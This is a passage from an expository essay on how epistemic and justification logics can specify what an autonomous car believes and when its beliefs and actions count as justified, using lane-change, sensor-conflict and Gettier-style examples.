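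Giving up axiom 5 is not enough if a similar principle replaces it. Wiśniewski considers ¬φ → K¬Kφ, which means that whenever φ is false, the system knows that it does not know φ. If φ is false, the system then believes that it does not know φ, so by D it cannot also believe that it knows φ. Anyone who believes they know something would therefore be right about it, and Wiśniewski remarks that one could "prove" Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers in this way. Adding Bφ → BKφ brings back the full collapse. For car A, the principle means that whenever the lane is not clear, A knows that it does not know the lane is clear. A designer makes this assumption by assuming that every dangerous radar fault raises an alarm.

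Halpern is most sympathetic to giving up Bφ → BKφ, because the resulting models are easy to build. Each model has a set W of all situations that fit the system's information and a smaller set W′ inside it, to which the system assigns probability 1. The system knows what is true throughout W and believes what is true throughout W′. Suppose A's radar reads "clear". W contains situations in which the radar is working and the lane is clear, and others in which the radar is faulty and the lane is occupied. W′ contains only those in which the radar is working. A then believes that the lane is clear, but knows that it does not know this. This accurately describes a machine whose designers had to assume a working radar, although it would be odd for a person to say "the lane is clear, but I don't know that it is".

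Halpern also shows that one can keep both S5 and Bφ → BKφ by restricting Kφ → Bφ to statements about the world, such as "the lane is clear". The derivation applies Kφ → Bφ to a statement about the system's own knowledge, and Halpern doubts that intuitions about ordinary facts carry over to such statements. He does not think any one of these logics is correct for every purpose.

### Two ways to find a machine's possible worlds

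So far, whoever draws the model has chosen the possible worlds. To apply the definition to a real machine, an engineer needs a rule that derives those worlds from the machine's state.

One such rule comes from interpreted systems, a framework that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi developed. It generalises the definition of knowledge from Moses's argument about preconditions. A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. An agent's possible worlds are all the global states in which its local state is the same as in the actual state. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with two processors and three variables, x, y and z, each equal to 0 or 1. Processor a can read x and y, and processor b can read y and z. If the values are 0, 1 and 0, then a's possible worlds are 010 and 011. So a knows that y is 1 but doesn't know the value of z. It also knows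 that b knows the value of z.

An observer can work out what each agent knows from a list of the reachable global states and a list of what each agent can read, without looking inside the processors. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) applies the same definition to people who operate machines. In one of its examples, a car has a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is not below the critical level, but cannot tell whether it is leaking. If the light may be broken, the driver does not even know that the level is sufficient.

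Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so knowledge in an interpreted system always satisfies S5, including axiom 5. Stalnaker's way of avoiding the collapse therefore cannot be used here. The definition also gives a machine no false beliefs, so describing false beliefs requires leaving out some possible worlds, as Halpern does with the smaller set W′. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* likewise keeps S5 for knowledge and derives belief from how plausible the situations are. In both approaches, someone has to decide which situations the car leaves out, because the local state does not determine this.

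The alternative is to start from sentences that the machine has stored. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, calls a sentence an explicit belief if it is in the agent's belief base, and an implicit belief if it follows from the sentences there and from what the agents take for granted in common. Suppose A's base contains just two sentences:

- The rear radar shows nothing.
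- If the rear radar shows nothing, the left lane is clear.

A's possible worlds are the situations in which both sentences are true. The left lane is clear in all of them, so A implicitly believes that it is clear. A does not believe this explicitly until the software adds a sentence saying so to the base. Either kind of belief gives a definite rule of the sort McCarthy asked for.

This approach starts from sentences but still gives a familiar logic. Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, proves that implicit belief obeys exactly the laws that hold in all possible-worlds models. These include axiom K and the rule about logical truths, but not D, T, 4 or 5. D fails because a base can contain contradictory sentences, which no situation satisfies together. The agent then has no possible worlds and implicitly believes everything. Axiom 4 fails because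 a possible world only has to make the stored sentences true, and the agent's base in that world may be different. If a designer wants KD45, the software has to keep the base consistent and correctly record what is in it.

*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing* (2023) contrasts its approach with interpreted systems, in which an agent's local state is abstract. In the paper's approach, the local state is the agent's belief base. The two approaches can give different results for the same car. Suppose car A's rear radar is silent only when the left lane is clear, but A's software never uses the reading. When the radar is silent, A knows in the interpreted system that the lane is clear, but by its belief base it has no belief about the lane, not even an implicit one. If the base contains "the left lane is clear" while the lane is occupied, A has a false explicit belief, which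 does not count as knowledge in the interpreted system. The belief base is better evidence of what the software is working with, but only machines that store sentences have one. Anyone with a model of a machine's states can work out what it knows in the interpreted-system sense.

### Logical omniscience

Under the possible-worlds definition, a system believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, because those consequences are true in every world where the beliefs are true. This assumption is called logical omniscience. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of someone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar, and therefore knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. Much of cryptography works only because real attackers are not logically omniscient, since an attacker who was would know the prime factors of any large number.

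The assumption can make a specification too strict. Suppose A's radar data and map together imply that car B will close the gap within two seconds, but A's software needs three seconds to work this out. By the definition, A already believes that moving left is unsafe. If A moves left before the software finishes, it breaks the rule against choosing an action it believes to be unsafe, although the software has not yet detected the danger. The assumption can also make a specification too lenient. If "the lane is clear" follows from A's data, A satisfies the lane-change formula even if the software never derived this and moved the car for some other reason.

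A specification can avoid this by referring only to explicit beliefs, but then it depends on how the software phrases them. If A's base contains "the left lane is clear and dry" as one sentence, A does not explicitly believe that the left lane is clear. Moses and Shamo take a middle course for human operators, counting what the display shows and what the operator can conclude from it in a few familiar inferences. A driver who sees 40 mph on the speedometer just after a 25 mph sign can conclude that a speeding ticket is possible, but not everything else that follows from how the car works.

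The same compromise would suit a car, because an engineer can list the rules that its program applies before each decision and count a belief only if those rules produce it. (Some logics instead attach a justification to each belief, so that a consequence needs a justification of its own.)

### From observations to beliefs in Rakow's example

Neither a local state nor a belief base explains how a machine forms beliefs from its history of observations. Rakow treats belief formation as a mathematical function, which she illustrates with the example of a car that judges speed by colour.

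The road consists of numbered tiles. The car starts on tile 1 of its lane, moves forward to tile 2, and can then turn left across the oncoming lane. The oncoming car starts at tile 4. If it is slow, it moves one tile per step. If it is fast, it moves two tiles in the first step and one in each later step.

| Oncoming car | Start | After the first step | After the second step, if the car turns |
|---|---|---|---|
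| Slow | tile 4 | tile 3 | tile 2, where it hits the car |
| Fast | tile 4 | tile 2 | tile 1, already past |

These movements form what Rakow calls the design-time world, a set of states and transitions that designers treat as the truth. The car has a list of goals in temporal logic, which ranks never colliding above eventually making the turn. Against a slow car, it can achieve only the goal of never colliding.

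The car observes only its own position and the oncoming car's colour, and its camera swaps red and blue when the cars are two or more tiles apart. The car assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, which is true in this world.

Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, defines a belief as a set of alternative realities, which need not include the true situation. Each reality consists of states and transitions with the present state marked, so it includes a past, a present and possible futures. Rakow contrasts this with the many approaches that treat a possible world as a single point with no inner structure. An autonomous car needs the extra structure to try out its actions in each reality before it chooses which action to take.

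The belief formation function assigns a belief to each history of observations. It also takes account of a knowledge base, which contains statements that the car has to accept, such as that a slow car stays slow. If the oncoming car is blue and slow, the example runs as follows:

1. The camera shows red. The function assigns the belief that a fast red car is coming, and in that reality the best plan is to move forward and then turn.
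2. The car moves forward, and the camera now shows blue. For the history "red, blue", the function assigns the belief that the oncoming car is slow and always was.
3. In the new reality, turning would cause a collision, so the car drives straight on.

The mistake does no harm because moving forward is the right first step in either case.

Rakow uses B differently from the lane-change formula, □(A moves left → B(left lane clear)). In that formula, Bφ is true when φ holds in every alternative reality. Rakow writes this as Kφ and reads it as "the car believes that it knows φ". Her Bφ is short for ¬K¬φ and means that the car believes φ is possible, which is ¬B¬φ in the usual notation. Under her definition of B, the formula would allow A to move whenever the lane might be clear. In the 2023 report, Rakow says that "knowledge" here means hard beliefs, since the car cannot check them against the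 truth.

Rakow calls a system autonomous-decisive if it meets two conditions. Each action it takes must begin a plan that is best in all the realities of its current belief, and the system's results must be no worse than those of any other strategy that uses the same observations. Two variants of the example do not meet this definition. In the first, the camera swaps the colours permanently and the car trusts it. A designer could still prevent crashes by programming the car to turn exactly when it believes the oncoming car is slow, but it would then turn only when its own simulation predicted a collision. In the second, the car does not know whether it started on tile 1 or tile 2, and no single action is best in both realities. An engineer who knows the starting tile can program the right moves in advance, but that makes the car automatic rather than autonomous.

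Rakow's main theorem is that an algorithm can decide whether an autonomous-decisive system is possible, given the design-time world, the goals, the knowledge base, the observations and a finite set of possible beliefs. The algorithm determines which actions each belief would recommend and removes from the design-time world every move that no permitted belief recommends. It then searches what is left for a successful strategy. If it finds one, it also constructs a belief formation function to go with it.

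The function constructed in the proof need not produce true beliefs, because the proof assigns to each history any permitted belief that recommends the right action. If falsely believing that a lorry was present made the car brake at the right moment, the algorithm could assign that belief, unless the knowledge base ruled it out. The theorem therefore shows that some set of beliefs would make the car act well, but it doesn't show whether the car's observations support those beliefs.

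### Degrees of belief

Sensors seldom settle a question completely, and a designer may want A to move only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the lane is clear. A logic can express this by giving A a probability for every set of situations. A believes φ, at a threshold of 0.95, if the situations in which φ is true have a total probability of at least 0.95. Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, uses an operator of this kind with any threshold from 0 to 1. (Wang writes it with a K, although φ may be false.)

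Belief with a threshold does not obey all the axioms of KD45, as the lottery paradox shows. A lottery has twenty tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, so someone with a threshold of 0.95 believes of every ticket that it will lose. If belief were closed under conjunction, meaning that anyone who believes several statements also believes them all together, this person would believe that all twenty tickets will lose, which has a probability of 0.

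The same thing can happen in a car that knows exactly one of its twenty sensors is broken, but not which one. For each sensor, the car believes that sensor works, even though it is certain that one of the twenty does not.

Under Wang's rules, if A gives φ a probability of at least α, and "φ implies ψ" a probability of at least β, then ψ is guaranteed a probability of only α + β − 1. If α and β are both 0.95, ψ is guaranteed only 0.90, because φ and the implication can each fail in up to 5 per cent of cases and the failures need not overlap. Axiom K therefore fails. Axiom D holds for any threshold above one half, since φ and ¬φ cannot both have a probability above one half. Whether axioms 4 and 5 hold depends on whether the system is sure of its own probabilities. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) assumes that it is and keeps both axioms, while Wang lets the probabilities vary from one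 situation to another and does without them.

A probability threshold for belief removes only part of logical omniscience. If φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ, so a system that believes φ still believes ψ, however long the proof is.

Raising the threshold to 1 restores closure under conjunction. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) shows that if the system has one fixed probability function, certainty obeys exactly the laws of KD45. The system can then have false beliefs only in situations that together have probability 0, which is a strong assumption to make about a radar. For a car, it is probably better to keep a lower threshold and apply it to the whole condition. For example, "the lane is clear and the gap is long enough" should have a probability of at least 0.95, because testing each part separately at 0.95 might leave the combination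 at only 0.90.

A belief can be about the value of a quantity, such as the speed of car B. Wang adds an operator that is true if a single value has a probability of at least some threshold above one half, which no two values can reach at once. With a threshold of 0.6, A has settled on a speed if it gives three possible speeds the probabilities 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, though it may be wrong. It has not settled on one if the probabilities are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21.

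Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) measure the strength of belief without probabilities. Each sentence in a belief base has a weight, and a group of agents combines its bases by adding the weights. The group believes φ with strength at least k if φ still follows after removing any set of sentences with a total weight of at most k. Suppose A's radar and lidar count as two agents. The radar reports with weight 3 that the gap is long enough, and the lidar reports with weight 2 that it is not. The disagreement has strength 2, the smallest weight that must be removed to make the combined base consistent. Removing the lidar's report leaves a base that implies the gap is long enough, while removing the radar's report, which has weight 3, leaves one that implies it is not. Together the sensors therefore believe with strength 2, but not 3, that the gap is long enough.

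At any given strength, this kind of belief is closed under conjunction, so it handles the twenty-sensor case differently. Suppose the base contains "this sensor works" for each sensor, with weight 1, and "exactly one sensor is broken", with weight 10. The base is inconsistent, but it becomes consistent at strength 1. At that strength, the car believes that exactly one sensor is broken and no longer believes of any particular sensor that it works. That is more cautious than the threshold rule, and perhaps too cautious for a car that has to rely on some sensor to drive. Weights are also harder to check than probabilities. An engineer can test a claim of 95 per cent by counting how often the lane was clear, but could not use such a count to show that the radar's weight should be 3.

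## When a system's belief counts as justified

Suppose two cars believe that the left lane is clear. One has tracked the lane by radar for the past few seconds. The other has a ten-minute-old traffic map that shows no traffic. B(left lane clear) is true of both cars, so both satisfy the lane-change formula if they change lanes now. A specification that allows the first lane change and forbids the second has to include the evidence behind the belief.

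### Reasons as part of the formula

Justification logic adds formulas of the form s:φ, which mean that s is a justification for φ. The term s names one piece of evidence or several pieces combined. Terms can express the difference between the two cars, because radar:(left lane clear) is true of the first and map:(left lane clear) is true of the second. Sergei Artemov introduced the first justification logic in 1995 to describe mathematical proofs, and Melvin Fitting gave it possible-worlds models in 2005.

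In the usual models, s:φ is true if φ holds in all the system's possible worlds and s is admissible evidence for φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) compares admissible evidence to testimony that a court lets a jury hear, which is relevant but may be wrong. The old traffic map is admissible in this sense, so the logic distinguishes the two cars' reasons without rating them. A designer can add the axiom s:φ → φ, called factivity, under which justifications support only truths, though this suits proofs better than radar readings.

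Two axioms describe how justifications combine. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, by Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026), still uses both:

- Application: s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → [s·t]:ψ)
- Sum: s:φ → [s + t]:φ, and t:φ → [s + t]:φ

Under the application axiom, a justification for "φ implies ψ" and a justification for φ combine into a justification for ψ. Under the sum axiom, evidence that justifies φ still justifies it when pooled with other evidence. For example, if one volume of an encyclopedia justifies φ, so does the whole set.

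Application alone is enough to build long justifications. Suppose car A's radar shows no vehicle within 100 metres (N), and its design manual contains the rule that the lane is then clear (N → C). The camera shows a dashed line between the lanes (D). Under the traffic rules, if the lane is clear, A may cross a dashed line (C → (D → M), where M means A may move over).

1. The radar reports N: radar:N
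2. The manual gives the first rule: manual:(N → C)
3. Application to 2 and 1: [manual·radar]:C
4. The traffic rules give the second rule: rules:(C → (D → M))
5. Application to 4 and 3: [rules·(manual·radar)]:(D → M)
6. The camera reports D: camera:D
7. Application to 5 and 6: [(rules·(manual·radar))·camera]:M

The last term records the whole argument, including which rule A applied to which piece of evidence. If 100 metres later proves too short, an engineer can search the car's log for terms that contain "manual" and find every conclusion that relied on the rule.

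Because each step of reasoning makes the justification term longer, the logic can distinguish what A has worked out from what merely follows, and so avoid logical omniscience. Terms can also distinguish statements that are true in all the same possible worlds. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017) treats a justification as the set of formulas that it justifies. That set can contain "0 = 0" without containing Fermat's Last Theorem, because a proof of the first does not prove the second, even though both are true in every possible world.

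Justification logic does not replace the logics of belief. Replacing every term in one of its theorems with a plain belief operator gives a theorem of the corresponding ordinary logic. An algorithm can also go the other way and fill in terms for any theorem of the basic logic of belief, which has axiom K but not D, T, 4 or 5. KD45 and S5 have counterparts with terms as well. (The algorithm finds reasons for the laws of the logic. It cannot find out why a particular car believes that a particular lane is clear.)

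### Justification graphs

Damm and colleagues adapt these ideas to cars whose sensors give conflicting information. They start from belief atoms, each of which is a source of information that the car has to accept or reject as a whole, such as a sensor, an operating rule or one of the car's goals. The formula radar:(B is fast) means that the radar has the information that car B is fast and is the justification for it.

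A belief group is any non-empty set of sources. It has all its members' information and everything that follows from combining it. If the radar reports that B is fast, and a rule implies that a fast car will pass within three seconds, the group {radar, rule} has the information that B will pass within three seconds, although neither source has it alone.

A belief entity is either a single atom or a group that the car has singled out as consistent, so it cannot contain contradictions, although groups in general can. A justification graph shows how the entities are built, with an arrow from each entity to its components, no loops, and the atoms at the bottom.

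In the axioms below, E and F are groups, e is an entity, and P means "at the previous step".

| Axiom or rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | E:(φ → ψ) → (E:φ → E:ψ) | A group has every consequence of its information. |
| Necessitation | If φ is a theorem, so is E:φ | A group has every logical truth. |
| Distribution | E:φ → F:φ, if E is part of F | A larger group has all the information of a smaller one. |
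| D | e:φ → ¬e:¬φ | An entity has no contradictory information. |
| Inheritance | E:φ → e:φ, if E consists of components of e | An entity has all the information of its components. |
| Perfect recall | e:Pφ ↔ P(e:φ) | An entity has the information that φ held a step ago exactly if it had the information φ a step ago. |

The logic also includes ordinary propositional logic and linear temporal logic with operators for the past. In its models, each source rules out some possible worlds, and a group's possible worlds are those that none of its members rules out. Every entity must have at least one world left.

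The recall axiom is stronger than its name suggests, because it prevents a car from revising its beliefs about the past. Rakow's car makes such a revision when its camera's reading changes from red to blue. The axiom causes no problem in Damm and colleagues' analysis, because they consider one moment at a time.

### The radar and the lidar

In their example, the radar reports that B is fast and the lidar reports that B is slow. Filled out a little, A's information comes from four sources:

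- radar: B is fast.
- lidar: B is slow.
- camera: the road ahead is free for 500 metres.
- plan: if B is fast, A should move over behind it; if B is slow, A should move over in front of it.

B has only one speed at a time, so no possible world fits both the radar and lidar readings. The largest consistent groups are {radar, camera, plan} and {lidar, camera, plan}. A treats the worlds of both groups as possible. It believes that the road ahead is free, which holds in all of them, but it has no belief about whether B is fast or slow. If A's only goals are to drive slowly and avoid a collision, it can stay in its lane until B has passed, which works in either case. If its goal is to change lane, the two groups support different moves.

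To resolve the disagreement, A needs to know which sources lie behind each recommendation. Damm and colleagues' general method finds them by looking for a contradiction. For the recommendation to move over behind B, it works like this:

1. Take the information of the group {radar, camera, plan} and add the denial of the conclusion, "A should not move over behind B".
2. No possible world satisfies all of these statements, because the conclusion follows from the group's information.
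3. Remove the camera's report. The rest is still contradictory, so the conclusion does not need the camera.
4. Remove the radar's report. The contradiction disappears, so put the report back. The same happens with the plan.
5. The radar's report, the plan and the denial remain.

The remaining statements form a minimal unsatisfiable core, a contradictory set that becomes consistent if any one statement is removed. Their labels identify the sources as the radar and the plan. The same steps trace the other recommendation to the lidar and the plan. Both recommendations share the plan, so the conflict comes from the sensors, and A can ask B how fast it is going. If B says it is going fast, and A trusts B more than its own sensors, A rules out the worlds in which B is slow and moves over behind B.

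A conclusion can have more than one core. Once B's message has arrived, the conclusion follows from the radar and the plan, and also from the message and the plan. A program that searches for a minimal core may return either pair, so the sources it returns are enough for the conclusion but may not be the ones A's software relied on.

In *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, a longer version of the same work, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) prove a result that lets ordinary software do the search. If no report is about beliefs, several sources can form an entity exactly when their reports, with the labels removed, can all be true together. If the sources form an entity, it must have a possible world, and all the reports are true in that world. Conversely, if all the reports are true in some run, that run can be made the only possibility for every source, and the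 sources then form an entity.

A small case study of the method used a Java program that calls Yices, an SMT solver, which determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. Two cars, A and B, drive on a two-lane highway. Each has a lane and a position, moves between positions in jumps, and can change lane or choose among several speeds. The model has a copy of every variable for each time step, and a separate version for each consistent group of sources. To test whether A's goal is safe, the program uses Yices to check whether the goal's negation can be satisfied. If it can, the goal might fail. The program then adds further constraints, such as a message from B that it will brake at the fourth step, and repeats the check.

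Damm and colleagues call this a toy example and give no running times or counts of cases. They also knew of no efficient solver for the full logic, in which reports can be about beliefs. The study shows that the method works on a very simple road, but not whether it would be fast enough for a car in traffic, where the evidence changes while the program runs.

### Sources without steps

Damm and colleagues give up justification logic's record of inference steps. In ordinary justification logic, if s justifies both φ → ψ and φ, then s·s justifies ψ, and the longer term records the inference. With axiom K for every term, s itself already justifies ψ, so s·s adds nothing to s. The order of the terms also stops mattering, and the justification for moving over, [(rules·(manual·radar))·camera], reduces to the set {rules, manual, radar, camera}.

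The logic gives every source all the valid consequences of its information, and no invalid ones, because it is meant to find conflicts. Two sources may contradict each other only after a long chain of reasoning, and a logic that credited A with just the first few steps could miss the contradiction. The logic also omits terms for logical steps because they would not help A find out which sensor to doubt. The drawback is that it again treats A as logically omniscient. An investigator can learn from the graph that the radar and the plan support A's decision, but not whether A's software had time to derive the decision from them. Nor would the graph reveal a bug in A's reasoning.

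Scherl's *A situation-calculus model of knowledge and belief based on thinking about justifications* keeps the steps instead. The situation calculus is a logic in which every change results from a named action, and DO(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in situation s. Scherl adds a relation E(t, φ, s), meaning that t is evidence for φ in situation s. The agent knows φ in s, with justification t, if E(t, φ, s) holds and φ is true in every situation the agent considers possible in s.

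Sensing and thinking are both actions in this system. Each sensing action creates a new justification, named after that action. Each thinking action applies modus ponens, the step from "φ implies ψ" and φ to ψ, once to everything the agent knows. The agent does not know a consequence until it has done enough thinking to derive it, so Scherl could describe a car that moved over before it had finished working out the danger.

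Scherl tests the system on a well-known puzzle. Henry is driving through an area that contains convincing papier-mâché barns, none of them red, and sees a real red barn. If he notices only that it looks like a barn, most people would deny that he knows it is one, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. If he also notices that it is red, he knows that it is a red barn, and therefore that it is a barn. Plain epistemic logic has just one formula for "Henry knows it is a barn", which then seems both true and false. In Scherl's version there are two justifications:

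- Henry senses a barn. The act of sensing justifies "barn".
- Henry senses a red barn and then thinks once. The act of sensing, combined with the logical truth that a red barn is a barn, justifies "barn".

Both count as knowledge in the formalism. Scherl says that only the second is true knowledge, but that this is "meta-information" the agent does not have. The distinction cannot be derived from the axioms, under which Henry's barn-sensing answers "yes" exactly when a barn is there, so a papier-mâché barn would never fool him in the model.

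### Evidence as sets of worlds

The evidence models of Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit leave out the names of the sources. A piece of evidence is the set of possible worlds in which what it indicates is true. Pieces can contradict one another, so the agent combines them into the largest consistent collections it can and believes whatever is true under every such collection. In the radar and lidar example, A believes that the road ahead is free and has no belief about B's speed, which is the same result as with the justification graph.

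Alexandru Baltag and colleagues use such models to define justified belief and knowledge. A body of evidence counts as a justification only if it is consistent with every consistent combination of the agent's other evidence. The camera's report passes this test, but the radar's fails because of the lidar's. Knowledge requires a justification that is true in the actual world.

Unlike basic justification logic, these models sort good reasons from bad ones by how well each fits with the rest of the evidence. But they represent a piece of evidence as a set of worlds, so if the radar and a message from B both indicate that B is fast, the model contains one piece of evidence where the car had two. A rule such as "do not rely on the traffic map alone" needs names for the sources, which justification graphs have and these models lack.

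### A faulty sensor that happens to be right

Suppose the radar is stuck on "clear", and the lane happens to be clear. A's belief is true, and A has what looks like good evidence for it, but few people would say that A knows the lane is clear.

This is a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 used such cases to argue against defining knowledge as justified true belief. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. The example depends on the evidence being fallible. *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)* (2012) shows that if "strong evidence" means a proof, Gettier's assumptions contradict each other. A car's sensors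 don't supply proofs, so its specification has to allow for such cases.

Factivity does not expose the stuck radar. Suppose a working lidar also reports that the lane is clear (C), and the designers assume that the lidar is right about this:

lidar:C, radar:C, lidar:C → C

The first and third formulas imply C, and C implies radar:C → C, so the stuck radar passes the same test as the working lidar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem using Bertrand Russell's example of a man who correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour (it was Campbell-Bannerman). The remedy is to remove the good evidence, lidar:C, and check what still follows. One can then no longer derive radar:C → C, but lidar:C → C remains as an assumption. This distinguishes the two sensors only because the designers assumed from the start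 that the lidar was right.

Artemov's model specifies, for each justification, whether the agent accepts it and whether it produces knowledge. If A accepts the radar, which does not produce knowledge, and ignores the lidar, which would have, A has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. A specification with only operators for belief and knowledge could record that A lacked knowledge, but not that A ignored a better justification.

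Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, make a similar distinction with two short axioms. They let a reason r also serve as a formula, which means "r is an adequate reason":

r:φ → (r → φ)

r:φ → (Br → Bφ)

If a reason r supports a claim φ and r is adequate, φ is true. If r supports φ and the agent believes r is adequate, the agent believes φ. Car A believes its radar is adequate, so it believes the lane is clear, but the radar is not adequate. On this account, Gettier's cases refute the definition of knowledge as true belief for a reason the agent accepts, but they do not refute the definition that requires the reason to be adequate in fact.

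A reason can be inadequate even when every statement it supports is true. For example, every report from the stuck radar is true on an empty road at night. Egré and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy undefined, but they mention reliability and counterfactual sensitivity as possible definitions. Under the second, adequacy would depend on whether the radar would have given a different reading if the lane had been occupied. For a machine, an engineer can test this by parking a van in the lane.

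In the models of Baltag and colleagues, whether A knows that the lane is clear depends on how the designer describes the radar's evidence. If the evidence is the set of worlds in which the lane is clear, the actual world is in that set, and A knows. If it is the set of worlds in which the radar is working and the lane is clear, the actual world is outside the set because the radar is faulty, and A does not know. The second description gives the more plausible answer, but the designer must have thought of the fault to use it.

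Scherl's system cannot represent a belief that is true only by luck, because it has an operator for knowledge, which satisfies axiom T, but none for belief. One could rewrite the sensing axiom to allow for a stuck radar. A would then gain no knowledge about the lane from a reading of "clear" unless it could rule out the fault.

### Defeated evidence

New evidence can also take away a justification that a system had. It may contradict the old conclusion, as when the radar shows a clear lane and the lidar then detects a car in it. Or it may undermine the old evidence, as when a self-test finds that the radar is broken. A should then stop relying on the radar, but the self-test gives no information about whether the lane is clear.

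The sum axiom does not allow for either kind of defeat. If the radar justifies "the lane is clear", then the radar and the self-test together also justify it, however bad the self-test's result. Artemov's base logic omits the sum axiom but has no rule for withdrawing a justification. Damm and colleagues also omit the axiom, because they could not find a meaningful example for it. However, their distribution axiom has much the same effect, since it implies that {radar, self-test} supports whatever the radar supports.

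Justification graphs still handle contradiction well, because the radar and the lidar end up in different consistent groups and A loses its belief about the lane. To handle the self-test, a designer has to split the radar's report into parts:

- reading: the radar shows nothing.
- rule: if the radar works and shows nothing, the lane is clear.
- assumption: the radar works.
- self-test: the radar does not work.

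Now the self-test contradicts the assumption. The largest consistent groups are {reading, rule, assumption}, which supports "the lane is clear", and {reading, rule, self-test}, which does not. A no longer believes that the lane is clear, because only one of the groups supports it. The same treatment works in evidence models. But as in the Gettier case, it works only for assumptions that someone has written down. If the software treats "the radar shows nothing" and "the lane is clear" as the same report, there is no separate assumption for a self-test to contradict.

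Egré and colleagues' logic needs less preparation, because it separates support from acceptance. After the self-test, the radar can still support "the lane is clear", but A no longer believes that the radar is adequate, so it has no belief about the lane based on the radar. When sensors disagree, A can't accept both a reason for φ and a reason for ¬φ, because it would then believe both statements, which axiom D forbids. The logic doesn't determine which reason A should give up.

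In Scherl's system, a justification disappears only when an action changes the fact it is about. Dropping a vase, for example, removes the old evidence that it was unbroken. A self-test does not change the lane, so it would have no effect on A's justification. For the same reason, evidence never expires with age, and the ten-minute-old traffic map would still count as evidence until an action in the model changed the lane. Scherl leaves the removal of justifications to future work.

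### Sources trusted without reason

When car A believes B's message over its own radar and lidar, nothing in the justification graph supports that decision. A belief atom is the only justification for its own information, and A either trusts it or does not. The formula message:(B is fast) would still be true if B's speedometer were broken. Evidence models have the same limitation, since they take each piece of evidence as given.

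Justification logic can at least require a reason to trust the source. Some versions have an axiom t:φ → !t:(t:φ), where !t is evidence that t justifies φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of !t include a referee's report on a proof and the output of a program that checks proofs. For car A, !t could be a log entry confirming that the radar reported a clear lane. A could also have a calibration certificate as evidence that the lane is clear if the radar reports that it is.

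1. The radar's report: radar:C
2. The log entry: !radar:(radar:C)
3. The certificate: cert:(radar:C → C)
4. Application to 3 and 2: [cert·!radar]:C

A specification can require the longer justification in line 4, which a source without a certificate cannot provide. The certificate is a report about another source's information, so it falls outside the setting in which Damm and colleagues can use an ordinary solver. The certificate may itself be out of date, or come from someone who never tested the radar. The specification can also require a justification for the certificate, and another for that justification, but every finite justification term ends in names that the logic does not analyse.

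In practice, a designer would have to decide which sources to approve. Let S be the group of approved sources, say the radar, the lidar and the rules for interpreting them. In the notation of justification graphs, the requirement on A's belief is then

□(B(left lane clear) → (S:(left lane clear) ∧ ¬S:⊥))

where ⊥ is a contradiction. By the distribution axiom, it is enough if some part of S supports the belief. The second condition is there because a group with contradictory reports supports every statement whatever.

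A car that has only the old traffic map violates this formula. A car that has radar but uses only the map can still satisfy it if the radar also shows a clear lane, because S:φ means that the approved sources support φ, even if the software didn't use them. To rule this out, the software has to record which sources it used for each belief, and the formula has to refer to that record.

The car with the stuck radar satisfies either version of the formula, as long as no other approved source contradicts the radar, because it used an approved source that supported its belief. Whether the radar should be in S depends on how often its readings are right and whether the car can detect when it fails. Engineers have to test the radar to find out.

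## When acting on a belief is justified

Car A can have good evidence that the left lane is clear and still be wrong to move into it. It may have ignored a warning from another sensor, or skipped a check it owed the drivers behind. A definition of justified action must therefore require more than a justified belief. One can find out how much more by starting with the weakest condition and adding to it whenever it permits a bad choice.

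### Four conditions on a choice

The weakest condition is that A believed the action was safe when it chose it:

A chooses α → B(α is safe)

This rules out a car that pulls out without a belief about whether the lane is empty, but not one whose software treats a missing sensor reading as an empty lane.

So the belief also needs support from approved sources, such as the radar. The software must have used these sources, and they must not contradict each other. A car with muddy sensors lacks this support, as does one that relies on the old traffic map.

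Suppose the radar shows a clear lane, but the rear camera shows headlights in it. The designers left the camera off the approved list because it misjudges distances at night. A's belief rests on the radar alone, so it has the required support, but A should not move. The definition needs a condition on defeat, which requires that nothing else A has observed or been told counts against the safety of the move or the sources A relied on. A source too weak to justify a lane change can still be good enough to stop one. A false warning can stop one too, so if a self-test wrongly reports that the radar is broken, A should wait until it has a reason to discount the report, such as a pass on a second test.

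The condition on defeat rewards a car for not looking. A car that reads its radar for a tenth of a second and never runs a self-test will seldom receive a warning about anything. The last condition is therefore that A has made the checks it ought to have made, such as three seconds of radar readings and a recent self-test. (For a software agent about to delete a file, the check might be to look inside the file or ask its owner.) Together the conditions are

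□(A chooses α → (B(α is safe) ∧ supported ∧ undefeated ∧ checked))

where the last three words stand for longer formulas about A's sources and its past.

A car whose radar has a fault that no self-test reveals can satisfy all of this and still hit B, which is acceptable because the definition concerns the choice and not the outcome. The definition works less well when A has no safe option. If a lorry brakes hard in front of A while B is alongside, A may believe that braking and swerving are both dangerous, and then the formula makes any action unjustified. In such cases the condition on belief has to be that A believed no other available action was better, which requires a ranking of bad options. The condition on checks needs a similar change, because every check takes time and the obstacle is getting closer.

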